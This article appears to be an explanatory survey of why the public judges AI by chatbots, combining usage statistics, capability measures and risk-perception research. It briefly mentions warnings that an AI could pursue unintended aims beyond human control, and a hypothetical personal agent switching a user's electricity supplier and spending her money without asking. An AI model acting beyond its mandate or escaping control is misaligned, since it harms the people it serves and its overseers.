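# Public perception of AI as chatbots and the reception of warnings about large-scale disruption

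## Chatbots, frontier models and the claim that the public misjudges AI

Most people first knowingly used artificial intelligence (AI) as a chatbot, a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in which a person exchanges messages with an AI model. People ask it for facts, recipes and better-worded emails. Many of those who build or study the strongest AI systems warn that the technology could eliminate jobs across whole professions or kill an unprecedented number of people. One popular explanation for public indifference to these warnings is that people judge AI by the chatbot, find it useful but a bit unreliable, and conclude that something so minor could not do so much damage. Polls in 2026 find that majorities are worried about AI, so this explanation may be wrong or only partly right. Testing it first requires establishing what "AI" refers to when two people disagree about it.

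### Models, chatbots and agents

A model is the part of an AI system that produces the output. It is a very large collection of numbers, which a company adjusts during training until the model responds usefully to the text, images or sound it receives. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. A chatbot is one way of using a model. Its software passes a person's message to the model and displays the reply. The company can switch the chatbot to a different model without changing the chatbot's name.

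An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file, then ordinary software runs it and feeds the result back. This repeats until the task is done or time runs out. Because of this loop, an agent can run the code it writes, get the error message and try again, hundreds of times if necessary, whereas a chatbot's user has to notice that the code is faulty.

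Companies sell both chatbots and frontier models under one name. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe a ChatGPT mode called Work, in which paying subscribers can have the browser operate websites that require a login, for example to fill out passport renewal forms or sign a tenant up for utilities. In late September the company added dots, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as "always-on agents" that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. Dots came first to the more expensive plans, and OpenAI has since opened them to cheaper paid ones.

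Two people who both "used ChatGPT" on the same day may have used models of very different strength, partly because access depends on price. According to OpenAI's notes on GPT-6, users of the free tier and the low-cost Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, and a special reasoning option for Pro subscribers ran on GPT-6 Astra. Ubergizmo's October 2026 headline, *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026), gave the impression that everyone got the same model. The line-up keeps changing, with GPT-6.2 Sol reported to have reached the chat tab on November 23 (MacRumors, 2026), but the tiers existed before GPT-6.

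OpenAI had already caused an argument in August by making an earlier small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the free default. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* pointed out that free users no longer had access to the company's frontier reasoning models, and that many people don't realize this because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT." OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the free model it replaced. Both statements are true, since the free tier keeps improving but still trails the frontier models. Someone who formed an opinion of it a year ago has missed the improvement and never saw the better model.

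Which model people encounter also depends on how they access the chatbot. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its text mode. When asked, voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Willison wrote that people feel the AI they can talk to should be the smartest one. His example is now out of date. According to OpenAI, the voice product has been able to use stronger models for harder questions since September 9, though which ones depends on the user's plan.

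### What a casual chat does not show

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that went unproven for more than 350 years. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. The new version rewrites the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

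Two months later the company did it again with less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, each in its own isolated virtual machine with no internet access. The company gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 results from the first attempt, but no researcher steered them. They divided the work through a shared database and finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. A person who knows AI as a chatbot that answers in a few seconds has no reason to suspect that the same kind of model can organise a thousand copies of itself for a day.

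In the second example, Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded briefing sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that some code-breakers were a little sad about how easily AI now solves their old puzzles.

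Single feats can mislead because failures get little publicity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a steadier measure called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The 27 hours is the time skilled people need for the tasks, not the time the model spends working. By definition, the model fails half of the tasks at that length, so a long horizon does not mean that it is reliable.

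### The mismatch, as its main proponents describe it

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, made an early version of the argument in December 2023, which Willison (2023) preserved on his blog. Almost everyone in Mollick's audiences raised a hand when he asked who had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one did when he asked about GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model and mostly reserved for subscribers. He had come to think that by giving away the "bad" AI, OpenAI was causing people to miss why a minority found the technology a huge deal while it "elicits a shrug from everyone else."

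A show of hands is a rough measure, but people who attend a talk by Mollick are probably keener on AI than average, so the share of GPT-4 users in the wider public was presumably even lower. It is harder to draw conclusions about people's opinions, because Mollick counted only which models they had tried. The claim that the free model left them unimpressed was an inference, and a person might be unimpressed by GPT-4 as well.

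Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a fuller account in April 2026, with two causes. The first, an update of Mollick's explanation, is that many people tried a free or outdated model, laughed at its mistakes and stopped there. The second is that the massive gains have been in programming, mathematics and research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes Karpathy's contrast between the people who stopped there and those who use the latest agents professionally in these fields. He thinks the two groups are talking past each other.

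Progress is lopsided partly because of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an automatic score strengthens whatever led to success. Code suits this method because a test program can pass or fail it immediately, while there is no equally quick test for a good condolence letter. In the passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy adds that technical uses are also worth more to business customers, so developers put the largest share of their effort into them.

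If people misjudge AI only because they use old or free models, a better free model would correct that. But if the gains are mainly in technical work, a florist could buy the most expensive plan, use it for help with wedding cards, and still see little of what has impressed programmers.

METR's November results give the second cause some support. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems and judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on such open-ended work.

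These results also complicate the claim that the public misjudges AI. The perception gap is the difference between what AI systems can do and what people believe they can do, so people can either underrate or overrate AI. A florist who has only seen AI used for wedding cards may underrate it. A programmer who has watched an agent rebuild a large program in an hour may overrate it by assuming that it handles a negotiation or a research plan equally well. A disagreement between two groups does not show which of them is wrong, or about what.

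The version that reached the widest political audience is probably *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published by the American news site Axios. It contrasts two characters. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly as a search engine and to improve emails or presentations, and doesn't understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches rapidly improving models all day, then spends evenings and weekends discussing with like-minded friends whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Both characters are types, and the article cites no survey showing how common either is.

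Even paying subscribers see less than staff at the big laboratories, who work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead. Outsiders, including governments, therefore can't see or check some of what alarms these staff, and would have to take warnings based on it on trust.

The argument makes two claims. The first is that most people use weaker models, or use AI for tasks where progress is modest, and take what they see for the whole of AI. The second is that this low estimate leads them to discount the warnings. Mollick and Karpathy address the first claim almost entirely. VandeHei and Allen address the second, but they report that many people find the technology underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory at the same time, which fits poorly with that claim. They also describe another reason for disbelief.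 When a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing." A person can dismiss a warning for that reason and still have an accurate idea of what the models can do.

### Two families of warning

The warnings themselves fall into two families, and chatting with a chatbot bears on them unequally.

Economic disruption means that many jobs and incomes change or disappear quickly. The best-known warning of it came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. People who hold this view think AI could cause such disruption by doing ordinary office work well and cheaply enough that employers stop hiring, even if it is not malicious or especially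 brilliant.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who warn of these risks most fear an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop. VandeHei and Allen quote Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives." Anthropic's head of alignment science, the study of how to make AI act as people intend, agreed that AI could kill humanity and personally put the chance of it doing so within a decade at more than 10 percent.

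Office workers can roughly test economic warnings about AI by giving a chatbot part of their job. Catastrophic warnings mostly concern systems more powerful than today's, so using a chatbot cannot confirm or refute them. If experience with chatbots does make people take warnings less seriously, the effect might be stronger for economic warnings.

### Belief, concern, salience and action

People who argue about "what the public thinks of AI" tend to conflate four things. Belief about capability is an estimate of what AI systems can do, which can be right or wrong. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks when people name the most important problems without being given a topic, so AI is ranked against issues such as rent and hospitals. Action is what people do in response, such as signing a petition, donating, voting, phoning a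 legislator or retraining.

Ruth, an invented example, keeps the books for a chain of garden centres. She uses free ChatGPT twice a week to soften emails to suppliers. It once gave her a tax deadline that did not exist, and she thinks AI is mediocre. A pollster asks whether she worries that AI could threaten humanity. She says she worries very much; she heard about the resignation on the radio and doesn't trust any of those companies. When the pollster then asks for the most important problem facing the country, she names the cost of housing. The following week she signs a petition against a nearby data center because she expects it to raise her electricity bill.

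Ruth has a low opinion of AI's abilities but is very concerned about it. The issue has almost no salience for her, and she took her one action for a reason unrelated to either family of warning. A poll that recorded only her worry would count her among the alarmed, while a study of her chat history would group her with the manager who doesn't understand the hype.

Suppose her nephew shows her an agent reconciling a month of accounts in twenty minutes. She now thinks AI can do much more than she had assumed, but her fear for humanity may not change, since it was never based on the chatbot's competence. She may start to worry about her job, or she may be delighted because she hates reconciling accounts. She still names housing as the country's most important problem when asked again.

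## What theories of risk perception predict for a familiar technology

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge the dangers of technologies, mostly with nuclear power and other industrial hazards in mind. How capable a technology seems plays almost no part in their explanations, so Ruth's mix of low regard and strong fear is consistent with them. The founding studies came decades before most people had used a chatbot, so any prediction about someone who knows AI as a chatbot is an inference from these theories, and some of them support two opposite predictions.

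### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from historical data which risks society accepts in return for which benefits. He concluded that people tolerate risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recall in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumptions led them to ask people directly. In their method, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on the same numerical scales, and researchers use statistics to find what the feared ones have in common.

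*Rating the Risks*, which the same three psychologists published in 1979, describes the basic design. Students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a civic club and a group of experts judged the risk of 30 activities and technologies. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others to match, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. They also rated each item on nine characteristics, including whether people choose to take the risk, whether they can control it, whether it kills many people at once and how much people dread it.

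The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, far above where the experts put it. They thought it killed few people in an ordinary year, but almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. So people can fear a technology that hasn't harmed anyone they know of, and AI is in roughly that position for a chatbot user who has heard the catastrophic warnings.

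The nine ratings overlapped so much that the researchers could reduce them to two factors: how much dread a hazard evokes and how well people think its risk is understood. Dread mattered more than perceived understanding. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people judged it and the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

Using a chatbot should mainly change how well people think the risk is understood, and perhaps only slightly. Someone who softens emails with ChatGPT twice a week opens it when she wants to and closes it when she is done, so the product feels familiar. But the original scales concerned whether people know the risk, and softening emails teaches her little about that. The catastrophic warnings describe something involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal to many people at once, which is close to how people saw nuclear power in 1979. The theory therefore predicts that using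 chatbots should reduce people's fear only a little.

In the 1979 results, people judged X-rays more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreadful than nuclear power, although both involve radiation. People might similarly feel calm about chatbots but still dread a runaway AI system.

People might also fail to separate chatbots from runaway AI systems, because they group hazards differently when they compare them directly. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which people judged nuclear and non-nuclear electric power to be quite similar, perhaps because both produce power. They also report that after someone put cyanide in packaged Tylenol painkillers, the public became afraid of other over-the-counter drugs, but not of foods that a poisoner could have tampered with just as easily. If people group chatbots and runaway systems together as "AI", feelings about either one can spread to the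 other.

An accident can also change how people see a familiar product. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor caused no immediate deaths but badly damaged the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat some accidents as signs of trouble to come. Ruth took the invented tax deadline as an ordinary glitch, but someone else could take the same mistake to mean that the makers don't control what they have built.

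The studies predict the average rating of each hazard very well, but they predict an individual's rating less well, and the question here is about individuals. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that the method ignores the social processes that determine which risks a society fears.

German researchers have since applied the approach to AI. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people in Germany rated 71 statements about what AI might do in future. They considered many of the developments likely, and often saw high risk and little benefit in them. Their overall opinion of a development depended on its perceived risks and benefits, and hardly at all on whether they expected it to happen. For a companion study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic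 AI experts rated the same statements. They expected more of the developments to happen and saw less risk in them than the public did, as experts had with nuclear power. This conflicts with the picture of alarmed experts and a complacent public, although academics who study AI are a different group from the laboratory staff who issue the loudest warnings.

### Whether a useful thing seems safe

The more useful people think a technology is, the less dangerous they tend to think it is. In reality, risk and benefit often go together, because people put up with a dangerous technology only if it is useful. One explanation for the mismatch is the affect heuristic, in which people base both judgments on their overall good or bad feeling about the technology.

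Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the idea with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In one, some participants rated hazards under time pressure, which left them less opportunity to reason. Their risk and benefit ratings became more strongly opposed, as one would expect if participants were relying on feeling instead of analysis. In the other, participants read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Reading about one also changed their judgment of the other. For example, people who read that a technology was very beneficial went on to rate it as less risky.

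A later replication with larger samples, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the three technologies. The one exception was that telling people a technology had few benefits did not change how risky they thought it was.

The affect heuristic predicts that people who think AI is less useful will see it as more dangerous. Under the replication's exception, their opinion of its usefulness should make no difference. Neither prediction supports the popular explanation that the public is indifferent because people find the chatbot unimpressive and therefore harmless. Under the affect heuristic, satisfied users should be the ones who dismiss the warnings, such as a florist who is delighted with how the chatbot words her wedding cards.

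Not everyone thinks this way. Slovic and colleagues found little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across their full range of hazards. They also cite work that sorted people by how they combine the two. "Polarized" respondents saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless, as the affect heuristic predicts. "Trade-off" respondents readily called an activity both risky and highly beneficial. A trade-off respondent could use an AI agent all day and still be frightened of it, which resembles how VandeHei and Allen portray the staff of the big laboratories.

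### Examples that come easily to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Asked whether the list had more men or more women, about four in five chose the sex with the more famous names, even though that group was smaller, because those names were easier to remember.

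Chatbot users most easily recall AI producing recipes, emails and the occasional silly mistake. None of these resembles a catastrophe, so a catastrophe should seem unlikely. But people also remember films and news reports, and most can picture a killer robot more readily than a spreadsheet agent. The theory treats examples from films the same as those from personal experience.

A familiar technology is not necessarily reassuring, and chatbots can provide frightening examples of their own. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They conclude that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's own lives, a strategy they also tested on about 1,000 people. Search volume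 is weak evidence for the availability heuristic, since it reflects people's curiosity rather than how likely they thought any harm was.

An event can also seem less likely when it is hard to imagine. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Those whose disease had vague, hard-to-picture symptoms came to think they were less likely to catch it. Similarly, a listener who tries and fails to imagine how software could kill everyone may end up less worried than before.

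### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels because it lies in the future, would happen far away or to other people, or may not happen. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope proposed that people think about remote events in terms of their purpose and significance, and about near ones in terms of practical detail. In their 1998 experiment, students choosing between course assignments gave more weight to how easy the work was when it was due soon, and to how interesting it was when it was nine weeks away.

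AI catastrophe is remote in almost every sense, while chatbots are familiar household tools. Liberman and Trope's idea suggests that distance makes people lose sight of a threat's practical details but not its significance. A person may therefore sincerely tell a pollster that AI could threaten humanity without ever asking what to do about it. That would produce high concern with low salience and little action, much as in Ruth's case, rather than the lack of worry that people often expect. Economic warnings are less remote, since a bookkeeper can name the tasks she would lose.

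Trippenbach and colleagues make a related argument from the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and nobody has a personal memory of an AI takeover. In the classic 1977 experiment on this effect, people recalled adjectives better after deciding whether the words described them. That is only weak evidence about how people respond to extinction warnings.

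They also consider an obvious counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion even though no viewer had lived through such a war. They answer that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is plausible, but if a personal connection can be found afterwards for any warning that works, the theory can predict much less.

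### Exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the founding study in 1975. In one problem, they showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Growth at the same rate gives about 22,000. On problems like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them first did not improve their estimates.

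METR's time horizon, for example, was about 1 hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues put its doubling time at about 3.6 months. Someone who sees a steady gain of 26 hours in 20 months would expect about 43 hours in November 2027, or about one working week. If they instead assumed that the doubling would continue, they would expect a tenfold increase over the year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

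Both numbers are extrapolations. The larger one depends heavily on the chosen doubling time, so it is not simply the correct answer that biased people miss. The two points alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days, or about 6.5 months, for the whole record.

| Assumed growth after November 2026 | Time horizon in November 2027 |
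|---|---|
| Straight line through the two points | about 43 hours |
| Doubling every 196.5 days | about 98 hours |
| Doubling every 4.2 months | about 195 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 270 hours |

The two points also come from different sets of tasks. The earlier one goes back to METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure. According to Newsroom America, the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so part of the difference between 1 and 27 hours could come from the tasks rather than the models.

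Statisticians have found other weaknesses in the time horizon estimates. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves.

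The sharpest criticism is that the tasks may not represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. People who expect slower progress than the curve suggests may misjudge exponential growth, or they may have noticed that real work is messier than the test tasks.

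Exponential growth bias may hardly affect most chatbot users. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants were given the numbers, but Ruth has never seen a time horizon, and her emails to suppliers were fine a year ago and are fine now. Curing her of the bias would not give her the data. The bias better explains why people who have seen the chart still underestimate how high it will go if the growth continues.

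### Do reminders of death make people reject the warning?

Trippenbach and colleagues also offer a more dramatic explanation, that extinction warnings fail because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They draw on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people control their terror of death by believing in a worldview that gives life meaning and by feeling that they live up to it. A reminder of death should therefore make them cling more tightly to that worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies."

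In the best-known early experiment, from 1989, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman charged with prostitution. Half of the judges first answered questions about their own death. They set bail at $455 on average, while the others set it at $50. Even taken at face value, this result shows only that thinking about death made judges harsher towards someone who had broken a moral rule. The argument about AI warnings depends on people rejecting information about something that might kill them, which the experiment did not test.

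The basic effect is in doubt. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found a fairly strong average effect. Later, a project called Many Labs 4 repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. The theory predicted that thinking about death would strengthen their preference for the patriotic writer, but it made no detectable difference, even in laboratories advised by the theory's original proponents.

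Pyszczynski and two colleagues replied that many of the laboratories had tested too few people, and that the effect appeared in some of those with larger samples. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data in many ways, including ways the critics favoured, and most results pointed to no effect. Two Norwegian experiments by Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad did not find it either. Given these results, the theory can't support a claim about how whole populations respond to extinction warnings.

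*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a small study of an actual warning, suggests the opposite. It surveyed 89 people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points, and 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer raised it. Among the 15 who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60 percent raised their answer, compared with 22 percent of those who knew it well. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend an event on human extinction are probably less inclined than most to avoid the subject. But if thoughts of death made people reject the message, newcomers should have been the most likely to reject it.

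People can accept a warning and still not act on it. Research on fear appeals attributes this largely to low efficacy, meaning that people doubt a response would work or that they could carry it out. This explanation does not depend on a fear of death.

### Where the theories conflict

The psychometric account predicts that familiarity reduces perceived risk a little. But it gives the most weight to dread, and AI as the warnings describe it is about as dreadful and uncontrollable as a hazard can be. The founding studies could treat nuclear power as one item on a list. "AI" is harder to treat this way because the word covers both the chatbot that fixes people's emails and the technology that might kill them, and none of the theories discussed here specifies which one a poll respondent has in mind.

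The theories make different predictions when Ruth's nephew shows her the agent reconciling a month of accounts in twenty minutes. The affect heuristic predicts that AI will seem safer to her if she is delighted. The psychometric account predicts that it will seem less safe if she mainly notices that the agent worked through the books without asking anyone. The availability heuristic predicts that her response to economic warnings will change most, because she now has a vivid example of a machine doing her job but still has none of a machine killing anybody.

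A researcher could test these predictions by showing people an AI agent at work and asking them, before and after, how useful AI is, how much control people have over it, how likely it is to take their job and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. If the same people then rate AI as both more useful and more likely to cause a catastrophe, the affect heuristic predicts perceptions of AI poorly. If they rate it as more useful but less likely to cause a catastrophe, showing the public what AI can do might make warnings of catastrophe harder to believe.

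## How people use AI and what they take it to be

People mostly use ChatGPT for everyday tasks like Ruth's emails to suppliers, rather than for work like the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's own records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Six of the seven researchers worked for OpenAI, which gave them access to the data. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly one for every ten adults in the world.

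### What people ask ChatGPT for

None of the researchers read the messages. A program removed names and other personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into a category. The model also received up to ten earlier messages as context for requests like "10 more". The team checked the model by comparing its labels with human labels on a public collection of conversations. The sample covers only personal accounts and excludes under-18s, people who opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in.

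Three kinds of request made up about 77 percent of messages to ChatGPT. Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice or a workout plan, accounted for 29 percent, and by mid-2025 writing and looking up information accounted for about 24 percent each. In two-thirds of the writing requests, people asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise a text they already had. Only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent were games or role play.

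Computer programming made up 4.2 percent of messages sent to ChatGPT. This fits the second of Karpathy's two causes, that the massive gains have been in technical work, because few messages ask for the kind of work that has improved most. The figure understates how much people program with AI. Technical requests fell from 12 percent of messages to about 5 percent in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving to agents and to AI tools inside their code editors. The people who see recent progress most clearly are therefore increasingly using products that most chatbot users never open.

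Work also makes up a shrinking share of ChatGPT use. In June 2024, 53 percent of messages were unrelated to work, and a year later 73 percent were. Work messages more than tripled over that year, to about 716 million a day, but personal messages grew eightfold. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the share of work messages kept falling until at least December 2025. Most messages from personal accounts therefore provide little evidence about whether the economic warnings are right. These figures exclude company accounts, where use would presumably look different.

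In *From asking to doing* (August 2026), OpenAI says that people are moving from asking AI questions to having it complete tasks. But the paper mainly compares work with leisure, not this year with last year. People are more than twice as likely to want finished output at work as outside it, and asking is still the largest category outside work. The earlier study found the opposite trend, with asking and doing level in July 2024 and asking growing faster after that.

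OpenAI also calls images and other media the fastest-growing use, at 7.8 percent of messages in the second quarter of 2026, but their share was already just over 7 percent in mid-2025. If the two classifications are comparable, the mix of everyday requests has changed much less than the models have.

Individual users do try more kinds of task over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed people who had opened accounts since October 2025. After six months they sent 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. The total may still be small, since someone who began with recipes and emails would double it by adding holiday plans and a question about a cough.

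### Who uses chatbots, and who pays

For the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. Of these, 51 percent said they never use chatbots and 49 percent said they do, including 24 percent who use one daily. In the summer of 2024, only 33 percent had ever used one, although Pew has since changed the question's wording.

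Only people who have used a chatbot can be indifferent to the warnings because their own chatbot seems unimpressive, which limits how far this popular explanation can directly apply. Some non-users may have tried ChatGPT once, laughed at it and stopped, as Karpathy describes. But 60 percent of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, ahead of privacy (54 percent) and distrust of the answers (45 percent). Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Their idea of AI must come mostly from the news, films, other people and the AI summaries above search results, which 60 percent of all adults say they read.

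Of the whole population, 42 percent use chatbots to search for information. A quarter use them for fun, a fifth for medical advice, 10 percent for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship. Of employed adults, 38 percent use them for work tasks.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. Of these, 93 percent had used a chatbot at least once, which is too high for the country as a whole. Ipsos put the figure at 58 percent in a 2026 study for the BBC. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and its users are unusually comfortable online. The results are more useful for comparing one kind of use with another. Among people who used a chatbot at least weekly, 64 percent used it "very often" for practical tasks such as writing or factual searches, while 31 percent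 used it at least occasionally for personal or emotional support and 25 percent for deep conversation.

Those last two numbers are compatible with the 1.9 percent in OpenAI's records because the records count messages and the survey counts people. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a failing marriage once a month and about everything else twice a day would be included in the 31 percent but add very little to the 1.9 percent. Only 1 percent of the British weekly users mainly got spoken replies, so the outdated voice mode that Willison complained about can't be what most people know as AI.

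In early 2026, at least 90 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. This fits the first half of Karpathy's explanation and Mollick's earlier show of hands, but paying doesn't by itself show people what the models can do. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan by their use of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many.

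Some people with expensive access to AI never use some of its features. Among people who use ChatGPT at least monthly through their employer's Enterprise plan, 14 percent have never tried a reasoning model and 19 percent have never used data analysis. OpenAI calls the gap between what the tools can do and how people typically use them a "capability overhang", and recommends training and national partnerships to close it. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* pointed out that OpenAI would benefit most if everyone used its products more heavily.

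Reasoning tokens also measure how much work the model does, not whether the person benefits. A florist who wants eight words for a sympathy card doesn't need ten minutes of reasoning. Her low token count doesn't show whether she is missing something valuable elsewhere in her business or has few problems that call for long reasoning.

### Do personal agents change what people see?

Pew also asked people in the United States to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that comes to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, but most people named something else or gave no answer. Eight percent named robots or science fiction, 7 percent images and videos, and 6 percent generative AI or language models. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned agents.

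The survey took place seven months before OpenAI released dots, its always-on agents. Meta has a rival personal agent called Muse. Such products could change how people see AI more than a better chatbot would, because they act while the user is doing something else. A person who comes home to find that an agent has compared three electricity suppliers and switched her to the cheapest has seen AI do something that a chat could not show her. The agent has also spent her money without asking at each step. This bears on her sense of control, which Slovic and colleagues found to matter a great deal in people's fear of technologies.

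Agents may have a smaller effect on how people see AI. Dots come only with paid plans, so Ruth and most other ChatGPT users can't use them. Some enterprise customers have never tried a reasoning model, which suggests that many people will ignore an agent even when they have one. And an agent that reorders dog food will probably seem like a convenience to its owner, much as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Pew found that 13 percent of adults own a vacuum cleaner with AI features, and presumably few of them see it as an early sign of superhuman machines.

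OpenAI's running statistics will be slow to show a change because *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI notes that the data probably underrepresents technical and business use. Pew's open question is a better test. If almost no one mentions agents in response to it in 2027 either, personal agents will have become one more thing people use without changing what they mean by AI. At the end of 2026, agents have most likely changed how a minority of paying users see AI, and hardly anyone else.

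### Tool, brain, search engine, friend

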